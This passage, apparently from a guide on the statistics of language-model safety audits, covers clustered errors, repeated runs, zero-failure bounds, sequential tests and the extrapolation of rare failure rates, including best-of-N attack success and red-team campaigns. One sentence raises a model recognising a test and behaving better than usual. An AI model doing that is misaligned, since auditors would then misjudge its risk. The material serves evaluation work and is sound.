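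A sensible rule is to cluster at the level where another audit of the same kind would have sampled different items. In the invented audit, that level is the template, because another auditor working from the same policy would use the same ten harm categories but write different templates. If the auditor wanted to generalise to kinds of harm outside those ten categories, the categories would be clusters too, and ten is a very small number of clusters.

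When two models answer the same prompts, the auditor should apply the clustered formula to the differences between their scores. Multiplying the variance of the comparison by a single model's design effect can be a mistake. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, points out that when every model answers every prompt, the shared prompts make the comparison more precise, so this correction would adjust the variance in the wrong direction.

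### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and with few clusters it tends to be too small. *How Many Sources* observes that language model evaluations often draw on only 2 to 10 sources. It lists several small-sample corrections from economics and statistics that help, but notes that they still depend on which clusters are in the sample. For example, an audit that uses two kinds of template can't show much about a third.

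Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered intervals in simulations like the ones they used for independent questions. They drew an overall success rate θ, then drew a rate for each cluster from a Beta distribution centred on θ, with a parameter d controlling how close the cluster rates stayed to θ. They then drew the results for each question. In small samples, both the clustered and the ordinary normal intervals contained θ less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian method based on the same two-level structure had the right coverage at every sample size.

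To run that method, the analyst draws many pairs of θ and d from prior distributions, weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of successes in every cluster, and resamples the pairs in proportion to those weights. The middle 95% of the resampled values of θ form the interval. The model gives the number of successes in a cluster a beta-binomial distribution, so the method also handles clusters with no failures, which most templates in a safety audit will produce.

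An auditor should check the prior for d before using the method. In this model ρ = 1/(1 + d), and Bowyer and colleagues gave d an exponential prior with a mean of 1. That prior gives a 50% probability that ρ is above 0.59 and a probability of about 0.01% that it is 0.1 or less. For weakly related wordings, a prior that puts more weight on much larger values of d would be more realistic. The simulated data came from the same distributions that the method assumes, which favors the method, but in checks with mismatched priors its coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals.

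### What repeated runs add

Sending the same prompt again also creates a cluster, with the runs as its members. Let p_i be the probability that prompt i produces a failure in one run, and let p be the average of p_i over the population. The variance of one graded reply splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = B + W

B is the variance of p_i between prompts, which arises because the model fails on some prompts more often than on others. W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance within prompts, which comes from the randomness of the replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. With n independent prompts and K runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

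(B + W/K)/n

Further runs of each prompt shrink only W's contribution to the variance. If ρ = B/(B + W) is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, then K runs per prompt multiply the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. At ρ = 0.8, ten runs multiply it by 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, so the variance falls by only 18% and the interval narrows by 9%. Ten times as many prompts with one run each would need the same number of replies and cut the variance by 90%.

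| Runs per prompt | Cut in variance at ρ = 1/3 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 40% | 16% |
| 10 | 60% | 45% | 18% |
| No limit | 67% | 50% | 20% |

The column for ρ = 1/3 matches Miller's example of prompts whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Measured correlations can be much higher. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times under each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have reduced the variance by a factor of 1.34, implying a ρ of about 0.75. The factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models, so repetition could narrow the intervals by at most 23%.

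Correlation also limits how much repeated grading adds. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. Ratings of the same item correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

A common mistake is to pool all the replies as if each were a separate prompt. Five runs of 600 prompts give 3,000 replies, and putting 3,000 into the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.31 points at a 3% failure rate. If ρ is 0.8 and the prompts are otherwise independent, the correct standard error is 0.64 points. On their programming problems, Zhou and Wen found that pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. The remedy is to average the runs of each prompt first and apply the formula to the averages.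 If the prompts also share templates, clustering by template accounts for both the shared templates and the repeated runs, since all the runs of a prompt belong to one template.

The Claude 2 model card mixes the two units, since its 4 harmful cases are prompts but each prompt had five replies. If a prompt counted as harmful when any of its replies did, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 replies were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. Kaur recounts that in one of the four cases the problem appeared in about half of the sampled replies. Replies to that prompt evidently did not behave like replies to unrelated prompts, so dividing by 1,640 would not have justified a narrower interval even if the number of harmful replies were known. Publishing the number of failures for each prompt would have let readers calculate both rates and their errors.

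### Dividing a budget between prompts and runs

More prompts always reduce the variance faster than the same number of extra runs, but a new prompt may cost more than a new run. Suppose that writing and checking a prompt costs c_p and that sampling and grading one reply costs c_g. A budget of C pays for n = C/(c_p + Kc_g) prompts with K runs each, and the variance is then proportional to (B + W/K)(c_p + Kc_g). Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the best number of runs:

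K* = √[(W/B) × (c_p/c_g)]

Zhou and Wen give the same rule. At ρ = 0.8, the ratio W/B is 0.25. If a prompt costs $5 to write and a reply costs $0.05 to sample and grade, the best number of runs per prompt is K* = √(0.25 × 100) = 5. A budget of $3,030 pays for 600 prompts with one run each or 577 prompts with five, and the second design's variance is 13% lower. Using two runs per prompt lowers the variance by 9%, so the exact choice of K matters little. At this ρ, one run per prompt is best when a prompt costs no more than four times as much as a run.

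Templates add another level. Suppose that in the invented audit 10% of the variance lies between templates, 70% between wordings of a template and 20% between runs of a wording. The auditor can double the number of replies from 600 to 1,200 in three ways.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Original: 60 templates, 10 wordings, 1 run | 0.96 points |
| 2 runs of each wording | 0.93 points |
| 20 wordings of each template | 0.84 points |
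| 120 templates | 0.68 points |

The auditor needs at least two runs of some prompts to know the shares. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of test scores in the same way, into items, rewordings of an item and runs, but uses only one run per rewording. Its share for rewordings therefore includes any run-to-run noise, so the paper treats that share as an upper limit. Zhou and Wen consider two or three runs enough to estimate the split, and regard estimating it as a better reason to repeat runs than the small gain in precision.

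Repeating prompts helps more when comparing two similar models than when estimating one model's failure rate. The variance between prompts partly cancels in the difference (see the earlier paired formulas), but the randomness in the models' replies does not. If both models have ρ = 0.8 and their failure probabilities correlate at 0.75 across prompts, these two sources contribute equally to the variance of the difference. Using ten runs per prompt instead of one then cuts that variance by 45%, compared with 18% for a single model's rate.

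### Experiments on repeated runs

A model can respond differently to the same harmful request across runs. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts from two public lists to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, which produced 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs.

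For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then measured how often the majority label of a few runs matched the majority label of all 20.

| Runs drawn from the 20 | Agreement with the majority of all 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

These figures mix temperatures, which most audits do not. A single run agreed with the majority of five runs on 98.7% of prompts when the temperature was fixed at 0 and on 90.3% when it was fixed at 1. In each case, the smaller sample is part of the larger one, which raises the agreement somewhat.

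Some of the instability comes from how responses were labeled. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests about copyright accounted for much of the rest. In the detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, the majority label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 runs for 89% of the 112 copyright prompts, but for none of the 15 self-harm prompts. A prompt set with fewer copyright requests would probably have looked more stable.

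*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and many more runs. It sent 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each prompt was run 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. In the conventional test used for comparison, with three runs per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. Over 100 runs per prompt, Gemma failed in 19.5% of replies and GPT-OSS in 7.8%, where failures included harmful replies, incoherent replies and replies without an explicit refusal. The rates for harmful replies alone were 5.4% and 1.3%.

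Broadwater concludes that tests with few runs understate risk. But the number of runs alone cannot explain the gap, because the expected average failure rate is the same with 3 runs as with 100. The paper's scoring rule gives 1 point for a safe reply, half a point for a missing refusal and none for other failures. Under this rule, Gemma's replies over 100 runs score about 0.88, so the two parts of the study probably graded or combined the replies differently. The share of prompts that produce at least one failure does rise with the number of runs.

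*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports on the same four models with the same numbers of runs, but gives the number of prompts as about 225. It is not an independent replication. In its three-run test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures, yet the average failure rate was already 14.4%. A few prompts that failed in all three runs accounted for much of that rate.

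Both papers report that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. A settled estimate can still be imprecise for other prompts. Broadwater's first study collected 9,000 replies per model at temperature 0, but at ρ = 0.8 they provide only about as much information as 112 independent prompts. The margin of error on Gemma's 19.5% would then be about 7 percentage points, rather than the 0.8 obtained by pooling the replies and treating them as independent. Broadwater avoided this error in the comparison of temperatures by resampling prompts to calculate the intervals.

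### Labelling a prompt and estimating a rate

Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because a single run mislabels about 7.5% of prompts. That advice suits auditors who need to know how the model handles each prompt, perhaps to choose cases for a developer to fix, or who worry about persistent attackers. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get a compliant reply, among the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one.

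Estimating an overall rate takes far less repetition, because the errors in single runs go in both directions and average out over the list. Since 7.5% of single runs differ from the majority label, the randomness of the replies adds a standard error of at most √(0.075/876), or 0.9 points, to a refusal rate measured on Larsen's 876 prompts. An auditor who can collect 2,600 replies would estimate the population rate better by running 2,600 prompts once each than by running 870 prompts three times each.

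Combining runs by majority vote can make the overall estimate worse. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time on 60 of the 600 harmful prompts and never on the others. Its failure rate is 3%, and one run per prompt will give 18 failures on average. With 20 runs per prompt, each of the 60 prompts has less than a 2% chance of failing in more than half of its runs, so a majority vote will typically count one prompt as a failure and give a rate of about 0.2%. Counting a prompt as a failure if any of its 20 runs fails gives a rate of almost exactly 10%. Of these three ways to combine the runs, only averaging over all of them still estimates the 3% failure rate.

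### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Replies still vary between runs at temperature 0, a setting auditors sometimes choose so that one run per prompt will be enough. In Larsen's study, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label over five runs at this setting, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%. Larsen suggests that the likely cause is small rounding differences when a graphics processor handles many requests together. The judge model also labelled identical replies inconsistently for 9 of the 154 prompts to which Qwen gave the same reply five times.

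Making replies perfectly repeatable would not make the estimate of the population rate more precise. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer on true/false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance within questions disappears but the variance between them rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. Wordings of the same template also remain correlated.

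The failure rate itself can also rise or fall as the temperature increases. In Broadwater's first study, the failure rate of GPT-OSS fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models changed little. Testing at 0 would therefore have overstated that model's failure rate in a deployment at 0.8. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that averaging over items, wordings and runs does not remove the effect of a fixed setting such as temperature, and recommends reporting how the result changes across settings. For a safety audit, the most useful temperature is the one users will get, with a second temperature as a check.

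## Bounding a failure rate when few or no failures are seen

In the invented audit, the model passed all 60 prompts in one of the ten harm categories. A high failure rate is therefore implausible, because a model that often failed would probably have failed at least once in 60 prompts. But the rate isn't necessarily zero, since the model might fail on the next similar prompt.

### The zero-failure bound

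If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When an audit of 60 prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 audits of this size would find no failures. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which suits an auditor who only needs an upper bound. The two-sided version uses 2.5% in place of 5% and gives an upper bound of 6.0%.

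Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives 5.0% for 60 prompts. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons reporting no deaths from a new technique and recommended it for samples above 30. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) for smaller samples, which is within about 1% of the exact bound for samples as small as three.

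The 4.9% bound is too low if the auditor picked the category because it showed no failures. A Bonferroni correction for ten categories raises the bound to 8.5%.

The bound is also too low if wordings of the same template behave alike, because the category has only six templates. Under the beta-binomial model described earlier, six templates of ten wordings each, with no failures, give a bound of 7.0% at an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1 and about 11% at 0.3. Putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula would give 9.0% and 17%. Kaur advises against that shortcut for published bounds and recommends reporting both the exact bound for the actual number of prompts and one that models the correlation directly.

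### Plans that allow a failure or two

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of prompts an auditor must run without a failure to rule out a given failure rate p, which is n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p), rounded up. If the plan allows one or two failures, the auditor needs enough prompts that a model with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of failing that few times.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures allowed | Up to one | Up to two |
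|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The zero-failure plan needs the fewest prompts, but it rejects many acceptable models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, well under the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. Its chance of passing is 76% under the 473-prompt plan and 87% under the 628-prompt plan.

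The table can also show in advance that an audit is too small. *RubricWorld* (2026), which describes a method for revising the rubrics that language models grade by, labels a claim "unsupported" if even a perfect result on the available sample could not establish it. In its example, four bounds share a 5% chance of error, and the limit on newly introduced grading errors is 8%. Meeting that limit requires 53 clean answers, whereas a single bound would require 36. By the same rule, a category of 60 prompts can't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, even if no failures are seen.

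### How the prior drives a Bayesian bound

The prior hardly affected the Bayesian interval for 18 failures in 600 prompts, but it matters a great deal when there are no failures, because the data then rule out high rates and do little to distinguish between low ones. After *n* prompts with no failures, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes a Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*) posterior, so the prior acts like *a* + *b* earlier prompts, *a* of which produced failures.

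| Prior for the clean category | 95% upper bound after 0 failures in 60 |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 4.8% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 3.1% |
| Beta(3, 97), mean 3% | 3.9% |
| Beta(0.3, 9.7), mean 3% | 2.0% |

Statisticians often use either of the first two priors when they want to assume as little as possible, yet their bounds differ by more than half. The last two have the same mean, and the weaker prior gives the lower bound because it puts more probability very close to zero.

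Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A new contrast agent for X-rays had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused about 15 per 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's rate. A prior centred on the old rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%, lowered the bound to 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they know and report the whole posterior distribution.

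In an audit, however, the developer and the auditor may disagree about the prior because they know different things about the model. A prior based on the previous version also assumes that the new version resembles it, which is part of what the audit should check. The zero-failure bound doesn't need a prior, so it is the better headline figure, with a Bayesian bound beside it if the prior is stated.

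However, a high bound isn't cautious in every later calculation. A newborn's positive test for a rare disorder prompted the article. The test had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for its false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the posterior mean put it at 5.3%. An auditor who used an upper bound on the grader's false-alarm rate to decide whether a flagged reply is a real failure would make the same mistake and underestimate the chance that it is.

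### Adding prompts after looking at the results

Suppose an auditor plans for 299 clean prompts but sees one failure, so continues to 473, where one failure is allowed, and then to 628 if a second one appears. Each plan is valid on its own, but combining them this way is not, because it gives the model extra chances to pass. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first stage, 7.6% by the second and 9.3% by the third.

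The error grows because the auditor extends the test only when the results are unfavorable. A model that passes at 299 prompts is never tested on the next 174, while one that fails at 299 can still pass after them. If the auditor could keep extending the test under the same rule, a model with a failure rate exactly at the limit would eventually pass.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Ordinary fixed-sample methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly found differences between the models in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, they did so in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated checks caused the excess.

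Changing the system or the grader after seeing the results has a similar effect. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that a classifier can look more reliable than it is if testers choose its operating point, the score at which it raises an alarm, after seeing the results so that it passes the test. A safety classifier tuned until it blocks every harmful prompt on a list must therefore be tested on a new list before the zero-failure bound applies.

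### A sequential test and a confidence sequence

An auditor who wants to stop early or continue after a failure can use a method designed for repeated checks. One option is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The auditor chooses an elevated failure rate and an acceptable one, here 1% and 0.2%, and tracks the likelihood ratio

Λ = probability of the results at the elevated rate/probability of the results at the acceptable rate

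The ratio Λ starts at 1. Each clean reply multiplies it by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.002, or 5. The auditor passes the model when Λ falls to 0.05, rejects it when Λ reaches 20, and otherwise sends another prompt.

With no failures, the model passes after 373 prompts. One failure takes 200 clean replies to offset, so a model with one failure passes after 574 prompts. Three failures in the first 230 prompts lead to rejection. If the model's true failure rate is 1%, the inverse ratio 1/Λ starts at 1, and its expected value after the next prompt always equals its current value. A non-negative quantity with these properties has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, the level required to pass. The chance of wrongly passing the model is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the results. The same argument limits the chance of wrongly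 rejecting a model with a 0.2% failure rate.

Testing a model with a 0.2% failure rate takes roughly 600 prompts on average. A fixed plan with the same two guarantees takes 913 prompts and allows up to four failures.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each reply, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences for evaluators who want to stop once an estimate is precise enough. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide whether a model breaks a rule too often on a given prompt, stopping when the whole interval lies above or below the permitted rate.

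*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple interval that divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes. The nth sample size gets δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²), and the interval is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)). The shares add up to δ, so the auditor can stop at any point. But the formula allows for the largest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1, so the interval is far too wide for rare failures. Ruling out a 1% rate would take about 139,000 prompts with no failures.

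A likelihood ratio gives a much narrower sequence. The auditor averages the probability of the results over a Beta distribution of failure rates, chosen in advance, instead of using one acceptable rate. The ratio is this average divided by the probability of the results at a candidate rate p, and the interval contains every p for which the ratio has stayed below 20. With no failures in n prompts and a Beta(1, 99) distribution, the ratio is 99/[(n + 99)(1 − p)^n], which rules out a 1% failure rate after 473 prompts. A poor choice of distribution widens the interval but does not reduce its coverage.

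| Method of ruling out a 1% rate | Prompts needed with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 299 | 473, only if planned |
| Sequential test against 0.2% | 373 | 574 |
| Confidence sequence with Beta(1, 99) | 473 | 718 |

The sequential test is better for a pass or fail decision, and the confidence sequence is more useful if the auditor also wants to report a rate. Both still require independent prompts. The auditor should send the prompts in random order, because an audit that worked through one harm category at a time could stop before reaching the later ones.

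### Kaur's argument about clean results

Kaur uses the same likelihood ratio to judge how much a clean result on a fixed test set should change someone's mind. The elevated rate is p_u and the acceptable rate is p_s = r × p_u. Most of the examples use r = 0.5, so the acceptable model fails half as often. After n clean prompts,

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

The new odds that the model has the elevated rate are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and a comparison rate of 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so even odds fall to 0.77 to 1. Seeing no failures is likely at either rate, so it barely helps distinguish them.

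To bring Λ₀ down to a target τ, the audit needs

n ≥ ln τ/ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ/[p_u(1 − r)]

If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds are O, then release is justified when Λ₀ is at most the target τ = 1/(L × O). For even prior odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01. The audit then needs 915 clean prompts for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

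Turning the formula around gives the lowest elevated rate for which a test set of feasible size N could provide the required evidence:

p_min ≈ −ln τ/[N(1 − r)]

For N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and a target of halving the odds, p_min is about 0.0014%. Below that rate, no clean result within the budget would halve the odds, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence, such as the extrapolation methods discussed in the next section. The paper doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, because the true rates for the most dangerous categories are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

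One failure in n prompts has the likelihood ratio Λ₁ = (1/r)[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1). The failure raises the odds by a factor of 1/r, and the other n − 1 clean replies lower them. A clean result and a single failure move the odds by the same factor, in opposite directions, at an elevated rate of about

p× ≈ ln(1/r)/[2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this is 0.13%. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if the elevated rate is below this threshold, and weaker evidence if it is above. At an elevated rate of 0.01%, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model has the elevated rate, while a clean result reduces them by only 3%. At 0.27%, twice the threshold, one failure is no evidence either way, and at higher rates it favors the acceptable model. At 1%, the auditor would expect about five failures in 520 prompts from a model with the elevated rate and two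 or three from an acceptable one, so one failure is closer to what the acceptable model would produce.

Kaur applies these formulas to the eight public test sets (250 to 2,100 items each) from the earlier power calculations. The table gives the factor by which a clean result would reduce the odds of the elevated rate, again with r = 0.5.

| Clean prompts | 95% upper bound | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Rate at which one failure weighs the same |
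|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | 3.5 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.28% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 14 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.13% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 39,000 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.03% |

A clean result on any of these sets is at least modest evidence against a 1% failure rate. Only the largest set more than halves the odds of a 0.1% rate, and none has much effect on the odds of a 0.01% rate. Public safety tests therefore have some value, but a clean score on one doesn't establish that a model is safe. The range of set sizes is also narrower in practice. The 250-item figure counts the benign prompts in XSTest, which measures over-refusal, and the 2,100-item set is a multiple-choice test from SafetyBench. Kaur acknowledges that putting them on the same scale is a simplification. The two best-known sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, have 400 and 520 prompts.

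### How far the argument holds

The formulas can be checked by hand. Kaur's first version gave 298 as the number of clean prompts needed to keep the chance of missing a 1% rate below 5%. But 0.99^298 is 5.004%, so the answer is 299. The corrected version fixes this and also changes 457 to 458 and 914 to 915. All three errors came from rounding down and make no practical difference. The arithmetic is otherwise unaffected by Kaur's affiliation, but the assumptions deserve examination because Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that could benefit from a conclusion favoring skilled attack testing over public test sets.

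The choice of the two rates matters much more. For an elevated rate of 1%, reducing the odds tenfold takes 255 clean prompts if the acceptable rate is 0.1%, 458 if it is 0.5%, and 2,281 if it is 0.9%. Someone can therefore make a test look adequate by choosing rates that are far apart, or inadequate by choosing rates that are close together. The zero-failure bound is harder to manipulate because it needs no second rate, but it doesn't show how much the result should change the decision, so it is best to report both calculations.

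The limit on feasible test sets is also a choice. A limit of one million prompts instead of 100,000 would lower p_min tenfold. At $5 to write and check each prompt, 100,000 prompts would cost $500,000, but generating them automatically could be far cheaper. The "impossible" region therefore depends on the budget, and it will shrink if independent prompts become cheaper.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because audit prompts often share templates. Using the effective sample size as an approximation, a clean result on 520 prompts with a design effect of 1.9 would reduce the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of about 4 instead of 14. Generating prompts automatically could make this worse if it mostly produces variations on a few ideas. None of these calculations corrects for prompts that don't represent the requests the auditor cares about.

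### Why an attack campaign counts as one trial

In an adaptive campaign, a red-teamer or an attack program uses each reply to choose the next prompt, so the prompts are neither independent nor drawn from one population. An unpromising first idea can lead to many variations on the same dead end, and a partial success can make the next attempt much more likely to work. If an expert tries 100 prompts in this way without a failure, the zero-failure bound with n = 100, which would put the failure rate below 3%, therefore does not apply.

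Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. Another independent trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first attempt. The zero-failure bound then applies to the probability that a campaign succeeds. After one unsuccessful campaign the upper bound is 95%, and after ten it is 26%.

A campaign that finds no failures can still be strong evidence of safety if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model but not an acceptable one. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean campaign reduces the odds by a factor of 9. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for an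 elevated rate of 0.1% with r = 0.5. If q₀ were 0.85 instead, the campaign would usually succeed against acceptable models too, and even five clean campaigns would reduce the odds by a factor of only about 7.6, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a failed attack reassuring.

These rates are invented to illustrate the formula, and real ones are hard to measure. To estimate q₁, the auditor must run several independent campaigns against a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harmful behavior. If 9 out of 10 succeed, the Wilson interval for q₁ runs from 60% to 98%. At the lower end, with q₀ still at 0.1, a clean campaign reduces the odds by a factor of 2.25 instead of 9. Estimating q₀ requires repeated campaigns against models the auditor already has good reason to consider acceptable. Kaur notes that developers often build positive controls but almost never publish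 the success rates. If the model under test recognises the campaign as a test and behaves better than usual, the rate measured on the control will be too high for that model, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

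## Estimating failure rates too low to count directly

A failure that happens once in a million conversations will happen about ten times in ten million. An audit of 600 prompts has a 0.06% chance of producing one, and ruling out such a rate by counting alone would take about three million independent prompts without a single failure. Several methods published since 2024 need far fewer replies because they replace part of the counting with a model, for example of how failure probabilities vary between prompts. Their estimates depend on whether that model still holds at rates too low to check.

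### Repeated tries when prompts differ

Testing each prompt once can miss many prompts on which a model fails only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT list to each of five open-weight models, repeating each request 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but it failed at least once in 10,000 runs on 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

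How fast this share grows depends on how much the prompts differ. If every prompt had a 1% chance of failure in each run, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b is a convenient way to describe prompts that differ. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the chance that a randomly chosen prompt produces no failures in N tries is

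b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

Beta(0.1, 9.9) also has a mean failure rate of 1%. The chance of passing the first try is 9.9/10. If all earlier tries pass, the chance is 10.9/11 on the second and 108.9/109 on the hundredth. The product of all 100 chances is 0.78, so the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is only 22%. The chance of passing approaches 1 because a prompt that has passed many times is probably one that seldom fails. After 90 tries without a failure, the chance of failing the next one has fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

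In this distribution, half the prompts fail less than once in about 16,000 tries. The 6% of prompts that fail more than 5% of the time produce about 65% of all failures.

| Tries per prompt | All prompts alike | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Beta(0.0025, 0.2475) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 2.8% |

The correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0 in the second column, 0.09 in the third and 0.8 in the last. All three have the same failure rate, so an audit with one run per prompt could not distinguish them.

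The difference matters when someone repeats the same request. If each of the 100 tries used a new, randomly drawn prompt, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% in every column, because each try would independently have a 1% chance of failing.

### Predicting the effect of more tries

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta model to predict how many prompts will fail at least once if someone keeps trying. Their method, SABER, starts from n tries of each prompt and chooses the a and b that make the observed failure counts most probable. For large N, the share of prompts with no failures shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), so the predicted share with at least one is

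1 − (1 − s)(n/N)^a

where s is the share that failed at least once in the first n tries. With s = 22%, n = 100 and a = 0.1, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 38%, close to the exact 37%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 prompts from HarmBench, with three automated ways of varying the prompts, two models and two graders. They used 100 tries per prompt to predict the share of prompts that would fail at least once in 1,000 tries. The published errors for the 12 combinations average 1.66 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed failure rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It usually underestimates risk because it gives any prompt with no failures in 100 tries a failure rate of zero.

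This is a tenfold extrapolation, and the true shares were all between 72% and 100%, so the test provides little evidence about models that seldom fail even after many tries. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, by up to 6 points.

The prediction depends on prompts with failure probabilities close to zero, where the data are least informative. In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, 78% of prompts pass all 100 tries. If none of those could ever fail, the share of prompts with at least one failure would stay at 22% however many more tries the auditor ran. If each failed once in 1,000 tries on average, that share would reach about 68% after 1,000 tries in total. A prompt with that failure rate has a 90% chance of passing its first 100 tries, so the auditor could easily mistake it for one that never fails.

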